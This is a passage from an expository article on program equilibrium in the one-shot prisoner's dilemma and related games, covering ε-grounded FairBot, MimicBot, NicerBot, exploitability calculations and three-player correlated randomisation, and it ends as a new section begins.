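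The 2013 LessWrong tournament gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Three of its 21 entries always cooperated. One entry cooperated with those three and defected against everyone else, which is how X_1 treats the copiers. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times to average out luck, that entry came first with 37.1 points. An entry that had defected against everyone in the original run came second with 36.2. Passing other programs' tests may have earned more points than exploiting the three cooperators, but the margin was small and the two entries differed in other ways.

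Oesterheld's argument is strongest when the opponent's author knows the theory. Such an author is unlikely to submit CooperateBot by mistake, so meeting it is good reason to suspect a test. Even then, the argument holds only if the author sometimes submits F_1 or something like it. If the author only draws depths of 2 or more, a program's reply to CooperateBot has no direct effect on its payoff.

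Oesterheld imagined a tournament in which programs learn who wrote their opponent and treat experts and beginners differently. Filan worried that programs would make this judgement in different ways and that some would get it wrong.

It is also hard to tell whether an opponent would keep cooperating if you defected. In a repeated game, a player can defect once and watch what happens. A program in a one-shot game acts only once, so it needs another test. PrudentBot, for example, tries to prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. A copier could check whether its opponent's text matches CooperateBot's, though Oesterheld found such additions unsatisfying and "hacky".

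The text check can work if both players adopt it. Suppose every copier in the family, including the one at depth 0, gets an extra line that makes it defect against CooperateBot. These modified copiers still cooperate with each other, because none of them is CooperateBot any longer, and they earn 4 against the real CooperateBot. The condition p_j ≤ 3p_(j+1) still guarantees that neither player gains by deviating, so stable cooperation doesn't require cooperating with CooperateBot.

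If only one player adds the line, both can do worse. Suppose a modified copier of depth 5 meets an ordinary F_3. Their simulations count down in turn until a modified copier faces F_0, which is CooperateBot, and defects against it. Every program above copies that defection, so both players get 1 instead of 3, even though neither submitted CooperateBot.

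## Cooperating with a small probability and otherwise copying

A player who draws a copier's depth in advance needs a separate program for every depth and has to keep the draw secret. The player can avoid both by letting the program make a random choice each time it runs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, writes such a program, the ε-grounded FairBot, in three lines. In words, they are:

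```
ε-grounded FairBot, given an opponent:
    With probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    Return what the opponent outputs against ε-grounded FairBot
```

The number ε is the grounding probability. With ε at 0.1, the program cooperates straight away one time in ten. The other nine times, it runs its opponent against the unchanged code of the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the result. Without the first two lines, the program would be the copier that never stops.

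Before the deadline of LessWrong's 2013 tournament, a contestant posted a program called MimicBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent against MimicBot's own source code and copies the result. A comment in the code describes the random cooperation as unlikely but necessary for breaking out of endless simulation. MimicBot was an ε-grounded FairBot before that term existed. Other contestants used the name MimicBot for the fixed-depth copiers F_k, and one reader thought that ε must be a chance of defecting. When the contestant asked whether anyone had written about such a program, someone replied that, as far as they knew, the literature on program equilibrium had not dealt with random strategies.

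### Why the calls end, and end in cooperation

Suppose both players submit this program with the same ε. The first program makes a random draw, and with probability 1−ε it starts a simulation. Inside that simulation, the second program makes its own draw, and so on. The chain reaches at least n simulations only if each of the first n draws starts one, which happens with probability (1−ε)^n. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the program halts against itself with probability 1.

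The same probabilities give the expected number of nested simulations. For any count, the average equals the chance of at least one, plus the chance of at least two, and so on:

(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + … = (1−ε)/ε

When ε is 0.01, the expected number of nested simulations is 99. MimicBot's author gave the expected depth as 1/ε, or 100, which is one higher because it also counts the outermost program.

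The chain has no maximum length. When ε is 0.01, about one chain in a hundred contains at least 458 simulations. A game needs two chains, one to find each player's action, so it takes 198 simulations on average.

As with the copiers F_k, the last program in every chain of simulations cooperates, and the programs above it copy that move. Both players therefore cooperate every time, however small ε is. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that the program can defect only if its opponent does. Two copies never defect because neither can defect first.

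The two programs don't need the same ε. Call their grounding probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. In a chain that starts with the first program, the expected number of simulations is

(1−ε₁)(2−ε₂) / (1 − (1−ε₁)(1−ε₂)).

If one program cooperates without simulating the other with probability 0.5, and the other does so with probability 0.01, the chain averages about two or three simulations, depending on which program starts. The higher probability keeps the chain short for both programs.

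The programs can still halt if one of the two probabilities is zero. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε at 0.1, a plain copier stops after 19 simulations on average, and both programs cooperate. A plain copier also never cooperates with DefectBot, so each player has a reason to submit one and rely on the other player's program for grounding. If both players submit plain copiers, neither program halts.

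The proof requires each run to make a fresh random draw. Oesterheld models the randomness as an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/128, for example, the program cooperates when the first seven bits are all 0. If a programmer passed the same string down to every simulation, every program would use the same seven bits. Two copies would then loop forever whenever those bits were not all 0, which happens with probability 127/128.

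### Every call looks the same

F_7 and a budget copier can be exploited because their opponent can tell the real game from a simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot gives its opponent the same text to play against in the real game and in every simulation, however deep. A deterministic opponent must therefore act the same way in all of them, and one that uses random numbers must defect with the same probability in each.

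The number of earlier calls doesn't affect what happens next, either. A copy that starts after 200 others has the same chance of grounding as the first, so the programs need no counter and the opponent has none to read. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about their programs, which extend this one to more players. They compare them to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, where the players never know whether they are in the last one.

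Even if the player reveals everything about the program, including ε, the opponent can't distinguish the real game from a simulation using its input. A real computer may provide other clues, such as the amount of memory in use, but the rules of the program game don't.

A programmer could easily lose this protection, as a suggestion from the 2013 discussion shows. One contestant worried that MimicBot sometimes acts like CooperateBot or F_1, which other entries might be designed to exploit. The contestant advised running two rounds of simulation before letting the program stop at random.

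To follow this advice, the program has to keep track of the first two rounds. The original program is G_0. G_1 always runs its opponent against G_0 and copies the result, and G_2 does the same with G_1. The player submits G_2.

An opponent can exploit G_2 by defecting when it reads the code of G_2 and cooperating otherwise. G_2 tests the opponent against G_1, where it cooperates, so G_2 cooperates in the real game while the opponent defects and earns 4. The extra rounds were meant to prevent exploitation, but they again let the opponent distinguish the real game from a test.

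### What an opponent can earn

Let q be the probability that an opponent defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. An opponent that never defects earns 3. Defecting changes its average payoff in two ways:

- The opponent gains 1 whenever it defects in the real game, which adds q on average.
- The ε-grounded FairBot defects when it simulates its opponent and the simulated opponent defects. This happens with probability (1−ε)q and costs the opponent 3 each time.

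The opponent's average payoff is therefore

3 + q(1 − 3(1−ε)).

The expression in the outer brackets is zero or negative exactly when ε ≤ 2/3, and in that case no opponent can average more than 3. Oesterheld states the result for two players with different grounding probabilities. If neither probability exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero, their programs form a Nash equilibrium in which both cooperate.

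The limit is the same as for a player who draws depths from a geometric distribution, because both players test for defection with probability 1−ε. MimicBot's author gave a smaller limit, 1/2, which would be correct if cooperating gave the other player 2 instead of 3.

The formula covers every opponent that halts against the ε-grounded FairBot, however complicated its code, because it depends on the opponent only through q. It also covers opponents that randomise, though simulating them doesn't predict their real action. If an opponent decides by flipping a coin, the simulation and the real game use different flips, so the two programs often end up with different actions. The average payoffs are still correct because the effects of the two players' actions add up in this prisoner's dilemma.

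When ε is below 2/3, any program that always cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, including CooperateBot, is a best reply to it. A player could switch to CooperateBot without lowering their payoff, but the two programs would no longer be an equilibrium, because the other player could earn 4 by switching to DefectBot.

The player who submits the ε-grounded FairBot earns 3 − q(2+ε) on average. This is lowest when q is 1, so DefectBot is the most harmful opponent that halts. Against it, the player earns 1−ε and DefectBot earns 1+3ε.

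| ε | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot | Expected simulations against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

DefectBot outscores its opponent by 4ε, which is only 0.04 in the first row. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld compared this to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who always defects gains an advantage over tit for tat only in the first round.

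### Paying for simulations with a known result

The last column of the table shows the drawback of a small ε. Filan found it wasteful that two copies simulate each other so many times before cooperating, when a program that searches for proofs could reach the same result in a fixed amount of time. Oesterheld basically agreed. The simulations provide no useful information when the programs are copies, since every possible chain ends in cooperation.

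Oesterheld suggested that a program could analyse its opponent's code for shortcuts before running it, as a compiler does. If the opponent is also ε-grounded, the program can draw the depth of the chain from the geometric distribution instead of starting the simulations one by one. It can then find the default action of whichever program stops at that depth and apply each program's response in turn. If every response is to copy, the draw is unnecessary too, because the default action is cooperation and copying it any number of times gives the same result.

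Filan suggested comparing the opponent's text with a list of known programs before simulating. An extra space would make the comparison fail, as it does for the exact-copy program, but this program would then simulate the opponent and still cooperate, only more slowly.

Both shortcuts depend on recognising the opponent. If the opponent's code is unfamiliar, the program still has to run it, and if that opponent is a copier that rarely grounds, the average length of the chain of simulations is still roughly 1/ε.

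### NicerBot and the second job of ε

In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Oesterheld credits another predecessor, a program called NicerBot that Jessica Taylor described in a forum comment. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It finds that probability by consulting a reflective oracle instead of running a simulation. The paper also cites a private conversation with the researcher Abram Demski.

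*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced this imaginary device for a theory of games that treats other players as an ordinary part of the environment. The oracle answers questions about what programs would output, including programs that consult the same oracle. No ordinary computer could do this for every program.

With a reflective oracle, two copiers no longer call each other, so there is no loop to stop. But NicerBot still needs ε. If two plain copiers cooperate with probabilities a and b, the only requirement is that a equals b, and any shared probability satisfies it. Filan remarked that plain copying could work with a reflective oracle, but that it would depend on the oracle.

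For two NicerBots, the probabilities must satisfy

a = ε + (1−ε)b and b = ε + (1−ε)a.

The solution is easier to see in terms of the probabilities of defection. The first equation gives 1−a = (1−ε)(1−b), so the first program is less likely to defect than the second, unless neither ever defects. The second equation likewise makes the second program less likely to defect than the first, with the same exception. Because each program has some chance of cooperating unconditionally, both equations can hold only if neither ever defects.

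The same equations apply to the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε both stops the simulations and determines how they end. The effect of ε on the outcome depends on what the other program does when it grounds and on whether it copies correctly.

### When the other copier defects by default

The calculations in the rest of this discussion follow from the program's definition, using equations like those for NicerBot, and are not Oesterheld's.

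Suppose one player submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and the other, perhaps thinking defection is the safer default, submits a copier that defects with probability ε and otherwise copies. This copier always defects against both DefectBot and a copy of itself.

Let a be the probability that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and b the probability that the other copier does. Then

a = ε + (1−ε)b and b = (1−ε)a.

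Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = ε + (1−ε)²a, so

a = 1/(2−ε).

When ε is small, each program cooperates about half the time. With ε at 0.01, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 50.3% of the time, and the other copier, which defects when it grounds, cooperates 49.7% of the time. The first program to ground determines the outcome of a chain, and both are equally likely to ground on each turn. Each program is slightly more likely to ground first in its own chain because it makes the first draw.

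The two players' actions come from separate chains, so one program often cooperates while the other defects. With ε at 0.01, the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1.99 on average, and the other copier, which defaults to defection, earns 2.01. Both players would have earned 3 if the second had also submitted an ε-grounded FairBot, so the second player's choice of default lowers both payoffs by about a point.

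Lowering ε in both programs doesn't help, because it leaves them equally likely to ground first. Lowering it in only the ε-grounded FairBot makes things worse. If the other copier defects by default with probability δ, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

ε / (ε + δ − εδ).

When ε and δ are both 0.1, this probability is 53%, and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1.89. If its player reduces ε to 0.01 while δ stays at 0.1, the probability falls to 9% and the payoff to 1.16, because the other program now grounds first in most chains and its default determines the outcome. A player who expects to meet programs like this would do better with a larger ε.

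Copiers with depth limits also do badly when their defaults conflict, and changing either player's limit by one can turn mutual cooperation into exploitation. With random grounding, the probabilities of the outcomes instead change gradually with ε and δ.

### How a rare error spreads

An opponent that shares the right default may still make mistakes. Suppose it is a copy of the ε-grounded FairBot, except that whenever it is about to cooperate, it defects instead with probability η. The fault might be a bug or a problem with the machine, and it can occur in simulations as well as in the real game.

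Let x be the probability that the correct program defects and y the probability that the faulty one does. The correct program defects only by copying, so x = (1−ε)y. The faulty program defects if it makes an error, and otherwise defects only by copying, so y = η + (1−η)(1−ε)x. Combining the two gives

x = (1−ε)η / (1 − (1−ε)²(1−η)).

If ε and η are both 0.01, x is one third, so an error that occurs once in a hundred runs makes the correct program defect in a third of its games. Each player then earns about 2.3 instead of 3.

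The errors do so much damage because the chain is long. Each time the faulty program appears in the chain, it may make an error, and all the programs above it copy the resulting defection. Only a grounding between the error and the real game can prevent this, because it ends the chain before the chain reaches the error.

An opponent that doesn't copy causes much less trouble than a faulty copy, because it doesn't respond in turn to the other program's defections. If it defects in 1% of its runs, whatever it faces, the correct ε-grounded FairBot defects in 0.99% of its games, a mild and roughly proportional response. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear whether a program should always, sometimes or never defect against an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

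With ε and η at 0.01, each program defects about half the time if both have the fault. If only one has it, the correct program defects in a third of its games, or in a quarter if the faulty program is just as likely to turn a defection into cooperation as the reverse.

The next table compares these two weaknesses for the same values of ε as before. The copier with the opposite default grounds with probability ε, and the faulty copy errs with probability 0.01.

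| ε | Cooperates with a copier that defects by default | Defects against a faulty copy | Earns against a faulty copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 33.3% | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 4.5% | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.7% | 2.97 |

When ε and the error rate η are both small, the rate of defection against a faulty copy is close to η/(2ε+η). To keep it below 5%, ε must be about ten times η. If ε is much smaller than η, the two programs defect most of the time, even though both were written to cooperate.

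One possible repair is to make the program more forgiving, so that it sometimes cooperates even when the simulated opponent defects. Filan noticed that a player could get the same effect by increasing the initial ε. Suppose the program forgives a simulated defection with probability g. It then defects with probability (1−ε)(1−g) times the opponent's probability of defecting. An ordinary ε-grounded FairBot with grounding probability 1 − (1−ε)(1−g) behaves the same way and runs fewer simulations. Forgiveness is therefore no better than a larger ε, and the 2/3 limit applies to the combined probability.

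A smaller ε thus reduces the loss to DefectBot but increases both the running time and the damage from errors. The best choice depends on the opponents. Suppose that some opponents are DefectBots, and that the rest are faulty copies with the same ε as the player's program and an error rate of 0.01. The player's average payoff is then:

| ε | One tenth DefectBots | One half DefectBots |
|---|---|---|
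| 0.01 | 2.19 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.73 |

Of these three values, 0.5 is best when DefectBots are rare and 0.1 is best when they make up half the field. The smallest ε does worst in both cases, although it loses least to each DefectBot. But a large ε weakens the incentive to cooperate. When ε is 0.01, a player who always defects against the ε-grounded FairBot scores 1.97 less than one who cooperates. This difference falls to 0.5 when ε is 0.5.

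## Turning repeated-game strategies into one-shot programs

A programmer could change two things about the ε-grounded FairBot: the action it takes when it doesn't simulate, and what it does with the result when it does. Oesterheld left both open in the 2018 paper and so obtained a general program for two-player games, the ε-grounded πBot:

```
ε-grounded πBot, given an opponent:
    With probability ε:
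        return the default action
    Let b be what the opponent outputs against ε-grounded πBot
    Return π(b)
```

Here π is a rule that gives a response to each action the opponent might take. The response can be random, such as cooperating 70% of the time. In the ε-grounded FairBot, the default action is to cooperate and π(b) is b.

A programmer can take both parts from any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move. The strategy's opening move becomes the default action, and its reaction becomes π. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent, becomes the ε-grounded FairBot.

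### Why a chain of simulations resembles a repeated game

Imagine that two players repeat a game, and that after each round it ends with probability ε. Now suppose that they instead submit ε-grounded πBots with the same ε, and that the chain starting with player 1's program happens to contain three simulations:

1. Player 1's program runs player 2's program.
2. Player 2's program runs player 1's.
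3. Player 1's program runs player 2's again.
4. This last copy of player 2's program grounds and outputs its default action.

The results come back in the opposite order. The innermost program makes an opening move, as in round 1. Player 1's program responds to that move, as in round 2, and player 2's program responds in turn, as in round 3. The program in the real game then moves at time step 4, as in round 4.

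The number of rounds also has the same distribution as in the repeated game. The program in the real game is at time step t if t−1 programs in a row simulate and the next one grounds, which has probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). The repeated game ends after exactly t rounds with the same probability.

In the repeated game both players move in every round, but the chain contains only one move per round. The missing moves don't affect the result, because player 1's move in round 4 depends only on player 2's move in round 3, which depends only on player 1's move in round 2, and so on back to the start. Each program's action therefore has the same probabilities as its strategy's move in the last round of the repeated game.

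In a repeated game, players receive a payoff in every round, while in a program game they receive only the payoff from the last round. The chance that round t is the last is ε times the chance that round t takes place, so the average payoff in the last round is ε times the average total. With ε at 0.01, the repeated game lasts 100 rounds on average, and two players who use tit for tat receive an average total of 300 each, while their programs receive 3 each. Cooper and colleagues prove that the same conversion holds for their later programs, which can respond to a longer history.

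### How much an opponent can exploit

Oesterheld proved that the programs inherit properties of the strategies behind them. For example, a program and its strategy are equally exploitable. He described exploitability to Filan as how much more the other player can earn than the player who uses the strategy.

For example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects against tit for tat earns 4 in the first round while tit for tat earns 0, and both earn 1 in every later round. The defector's total advantage is 4, however long the game lasts. Multiplying this by ε gives 4ε, DefectBot's advantage over the ε-grounded FairBot.

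The general argument is short when each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's. In the repeated game, an opponent's action affects the payoffs in that round. With probability 1−ε there is a next round, in which the action also determines π's response. After that, π ignores it. The opponent faces the same calculation in every round, so it can't do better than to repeat the best action.

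An opponent in the program game can't tell the calls apart, so it must use the same probabilities in each. Its best response is again a single action, which earns ε times its payoff in the repeated game. Therefore, if two strategies of this kind are an equilibrium of the repeated game, their programs are an equilibrium of the program game.

Payoffs in the program game can differ from those in the repeated game when they aren't sums of separate contributions from each player's choice, although Oesterheld told Filan that the transfer holds for any repeated game. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 earns 1 if the choices match while player 2 earns 1 if they differ. Player 1 starts with heads and then copies player 2's previous choice. In the repeated game, player 2 can win every round by starting with tails and then alternating. In the program game, player 2's program can't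 alternate because it has no information about which round it is in. It can only randomise, and its coin flips in the real game are independent of those in the simulation. With ε at 0.1, it wins just over half the time at best.

The difference protects the copier here, but it can also lower both players' payoffs. Suppose both players earn 1 for matching, and both use a strategy that starts with heads and then plays the opposite of the other's last move. In the repeated game they both play heads, then both play tails, and always match. Their programs run separate chains, which usually have different lengths, so when ε is small, they match only about half the time. Cooper and colleagues find no simple general relationship between payoffs in repeated games and those of programs with private randomness, but they find an exact one when payoffs are additive.

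### Contributions from 0 to 10

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection both punishes the other player and protects oneself. Filan pointed out that in other games these may be different actions, so a programmer has to decide whether π should punish or protect. Oesterheld added that π could instead respond a little more cooperatively than the opponent acted, in the hope of reaching a better outcome over several rounds.

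Suppose each player has 10 units and chooses how many to contribute. Each unit a player keeps is worth 0.1 to that player, and each unit they contribute is worth 0.3 to the other player. Contributing everything or nothing gives the same payoffs as cooperating or defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

Now take a program that contributes 0 by default and otherwise contributes one unit more than its simulated opponent, up to 10. When it plays a copy of itself, the innermost program contributes 0, the next contributes 1, and so on. A chain with n simulations ends in a contribution of n, or 10 if n is larger. The average contribution is

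(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + … + (1−ε)^10.

When ε is 0.05, the program contributes about 7.6 units on average and the full 10 in 60% of games. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises these figures to about 9.5 units and 90%. A smaller ε helps because it makes the repeated game longer on average, while the climb from 0 to 10 still takes the same number of rounds.

A simpler program contributes 10 by default and otherwise copies its opponent. The table compares what the two programs earn against three opponents. One of these is a copier that contributes 0 by default, and both sides use the same ε.

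| Opponent | Adds one, ε = 0.01 | Copies, ε = 0.01 | Adds one, ε = 0.05 | Copies, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 2.89 | 3 | 2.52 | 3 |
| A copier that starts at 0 | 2.78 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Always contributes 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Adding one unit to the opponent's contribution works better than just copying it when the opponent is the copier that starts at 0. Two copiers with opposite defaults each contribute everything or nothing, depending on which one grounds first. If one program instead adds a unit at each of its turns, contributions rise whichever program grounds. However, that program gives away one unit in almost every game against an opponent that never contributes.

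When there are only two actions, raising ε has the same effect as making the response more forgiving. The effects differ when there are eleven because, as Oesterheld told Filan, a program can then be slightly more cooperative every time instead of fully cooperative some of the time.

But two copies of the program that adds one are not an equilibrium. The program contributes 10 whether its opponent contributes 9 or 10, so contributing the tenth unit lowers the opponent's payoff by 0.1 without raising the program's contribution. The best reply is to contribute 9 every time, which earns 2.95 when ε is 0.05, compared with 2.52 for another copy. Copying with a default of 10 is an equilibrium whenever ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld expected something like this, suggesting that punishment is probably enough to work out which equilibria exist, but that a program meant for unfamiliar opponents should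 sometimes move towards cooperation.

### What one remembered action leaves out

An ε-grounded πBot responds to a single action. It has no record of its opponent's earlier actions, its own previous action, or how many rounds came before.

Filan's example of a strategy this excludes is "win-stay, lose-switch", in which a player repeats their last move if the other player cooperated and changes it if the other defected. Two such players recover quickly from a mistake. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round, and then both switch back to cooperation. In a chain of ε-grounded FairBots, by contrast, every program above a mistaken defection copies it, including the one in the real game. An ε-grounded πBot can't follow win-stay, lose-switch because it has no access to its own last move.

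Permanent punishment, in which a player defects forever after a single defection, is also impossible. If ε is 0.01 and an opponent defects in 1% of its runs, the ε-grounded FairBot defects in about 1% of its games. A program with access to every earlier round would find at least one defection in about half of its games.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't need such harsh punishment, because an opponent gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other program responds. The memory limit matters more when an agreement requires a player to vary their actions. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a trust game. Player 1 receives $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then keeps either $4 or $2 and returns the rest.

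Suppose the players want player 1 always to send the money and player 2 to choose at random between the two divisions, so that each ends up with about $3. Cooper and colleagues' later programs can sustain this outcome, but two ε-grounded πBots can't. If player 1's program always sends the money, it must do so whichever division its simulation produces. Player 2 would then gain by taking $4 every time, and player 1 would do better to keep the $3. Two ε-grounded πBots can still sustain the outcome in which player 2 always returns $4, because player 1's program can keep the money if player 2 takes $4 in the simulation.

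The same problem rules out some lopsided agreements in the prisoner's dilemma. In Oesterheld's example for Tennenholtz's theorem, one player cooperates 60% of the time and earns 3.4, while the other always cooperates and earns 1.8. No two ε-grounded πBots can sustain this outcome. The first player sometimes cooperates, so in equilibrium cooperating must earn it at least as much as defecting. A program that always cooperates can't earn more than 3, so the first player can't either. A player who never cooperates also can't earn more than 3, because the other player then has no reason to cooperate and both earn 1.

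Every pair of payoffs between 1 and 3 is possible, though, if ε is at most 1/3. A player can choose π so that their opponent earns the same amount whatever the opponent does. For example, with ε at 0.1, a program could defect by default, cooperate with probability 20/27 after a simulated cooperation, and cooperate with probability 10/27 after a simulated defection. An opponent that always cooperates earns 3 × 0.9 × 20/27 = 2, and one that always defects earns 1 + 3 × 0.9 × 10/27 = 2. If each player fixes the other's payoff like this, neither can gain by changing programs, so the programs are in equilibrium.

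Game theorists call such a strategy an equalizer. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) proves more generally that strategies using only the opponent's last move are enough to enforce additive constraints on payoffs. It also works out how likely the game must be to continue for equalizers and several other kinds of strategy to work.

On a graph of the two players' payoffs, the pairs that ε-grounded πBots can sustain form a square covering three quarters of the area that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. The remaining quarter consists of agreements that give one player more than 3. Equalizers also provide weaker stability than copying does. A player who faces an equalizer loses nothing by switching to DefectBot, though the switch may greatly reduce the other player's payoff. Against an ε-grounded FairBot with ε below 2/3, the same switch lowers the player's own payoff.

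## Three or more players and a shared random sequence

In a three-player game, the obvious extension of the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. Unless ε is large, programs written this way usually run forever.

### Why simulating both opponents fails

With two players, each program starts at most one simulation, so the calls form a chain. With three, each program that doesn't ground starts two, so the calls form a tree. If each program grounds with probability ε, it starts 2(1−ε) simulations on average. When ε is 0.1, the expected number of simulations is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

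A program that grounds ends only its own branch, while the others keep growing. Cooper and colleagues work out how likely the whole tree is to end. Let f(t) be the probability that the simulations nest at most t levels deep. A depth of 0 means that the program grounds immediately, so f(0) = ε. To stay within t levels, the program must either ground or start two simulations that each stay within t−1 levels:

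f(t) = ε + (1−ε) f(t−1)²

When ε is 0.1, the values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, 0.1110 and so on, and they never exceed 1/9. For any ε below 1/2, the limit is ε/(1−ε). The first value is below it, and if f(t−1) is at most ε/(1−ε), then

f(t) ≤ ε + ε²/(1−ε) = ε/(1−ε).

With ε at 0.1, each program has an 11% chance of ever halting. All three must halt for the game to finish, and because they make separate random draws, the chance of that is about 1 in 729.

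With three players, a smaller ε makes halting less likely, whereas in a two-player game it only makes the chain of simulations longer. When ε is 0.01, each program has about a 1% chance of halting. Raising ε to 1/2 makes every program halt with probability 1, but the average number of simulations is still infinite. Above 1/2 the average is finite, but each program ignores its opponents more than half the time. More players require a larger ε, because a program is certain to halt only if it starts no more than one simulation on average. With ten opponents, ε must be at least 0.9.

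The same limit restricts memory in two-player games. To play win-stay, lose-switch, a program would have to simulate itself as well as its opponent, and the calls would branch in the same way.

### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can keep the calls in a single chain by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. If all three cooperate, each earns 3. A lone defector earns 4 and leaves the others with 2.

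Suppose each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent. Player 1 then switches to a program that defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that player 2's program defects, which by symmetry is the same for player 3's. Player 2's program simulates player 1's with probability (1−ε)/2 and player 3's with probability (1−ε)/2, so

p = (1−ε)q/2 + (1−ε)p/2, which gives p = q(1−ε)/(1+ε).

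Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses p from each of the other two players. Defecting doesn't raise player 1's total payoff if 2p is at least q, which is true when ε ≤ 1/3.

The players can also arrange the simulations in a ring, in which player 1's program simulates player 2's, player 2's simulates player 3's, and player 3's simulates player 1's. If player 1 defects, player 3's program copies this with probability 1−ε and player 2's with probability (1−ε)². These probabilities add up to at least 1 when ε is at most about 0.38, so ε can be slightly larger in the ring than with the random choice.

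Both schemes work because defection punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues constructed another game in which this does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nothing, or punish one of the others by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. The most important outcomes are:

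| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 0, 8, 8 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes player 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

Suppose player 2 defects first. If player 3 defects in response, player 2 still earns 8, more than the 6 from cooperation. Player 2 is worse off only if player 1 also punishes player 2. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 earns 11.

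Player 1's program can't tell from one simulation which player to punish. If it simulates player 3's program and finds that it defects, player 3 may have defected unprovoked or may be responding to player 2. Suppose ε is 0.01, player 2 always defects, player 3's program copies player 2's action, and player 1's program simulates one of them at random and punishes that player for defecting. It punishes player 2 in 49.5% of games and player 3 in 49%, so the transfers almost cancel out, and player 2 earns about 8.

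Player 1's program cannot deter both opponents by adjusting how often it simulates each one. Cooper and colleagues show that to deter player 2, the probability of simulating player 2 must exceed that of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3, and deterring player 3 requires the reverse. Even a program that simulated both would usually find both defecting, and it would need a record of several rounds to tell which one defected first.

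### How every branch can stop together

Two ε-grounded FairBots can loop forever if they pass the same random string down to every simulation. In Cooper and colleagues' solution, the programs also pass down one random string, but they first remove some numbers from the front.

In their setting, every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, as well as a private sequence of its own. They call their program the correlated ε-grounded πBot. In words, it does the following:

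```
correlated ε-grounded πBot, given the other programs,
a shared sequence and a private sequence:
    Let T be the number of shared numbers before the first one below ε
    For t = 1, 2, ..., T:
        Run every program, including this one,
            with the first T+1−t shared numbers removed
        Record their actions as round t
    Return π(all recorded rounds)
```

The first instruction sets the program's time step to T+1. If the first number is below ε, T is 0, and the program makes its opening move without simulating anyone.

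Otherwise, the loop simulates all the earlier rounds. Removing numbers from the front of the sequence moves the first number below ε closer to the front, which puts the simulated programs on an earlier time step. Removing T numbers puts them on time step 1, and removing one puts them on time step T.

In the last line, π responds to every player's actions in all earlier rounds, whereas the ε-grounded πBot for two players could respond only to its opponent's last action. The new π may also use the first number in its private sequence and the first number in the shared sequence, which lets the players randomise together.

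For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so there are three earlier rounds and the real game is time step 4. Cooper and colleagues suggest simple responses for the game with the punisher. Player 1's program cooperates until someone defects and then punishes whoever defected first. The programs of players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then defect themselves. If player 2 instead submits DefectBot, player 1's program records three rounds and then acts:

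| Round | Shared numbers the programs receive | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, … | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, … | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |
| Real game | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | Punishes player 2 | Defects | Defects |

In the first round, player 2 defects while player 3 is still cooperating. Player 3's program computes the same three rounds, so both players respond to the same history, and player 2 earns 5.

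DefectBot escapes punishment only when the real game is time step 1, which happens with probability ε, and it then earns 11. Its average payoff is 5 + 6ε, which is less than the 6 from cooperation when ε is below 1/6. Waiting to defect doesn't help. Whenever player 2's program first defects, the current time step is the real game with probability ε, and the program gains 5. With probability 1−ε the real game comes later, and the program loses 1.

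A program on time step 2 can't determine whether it is running in the real game or in a simulation run by a program on a later time step. It can work out from the shared sequence how many rounds came before, but not how many come after, because the numbers needed for that are no longer in the sequence.

### Many copies of the same simulation

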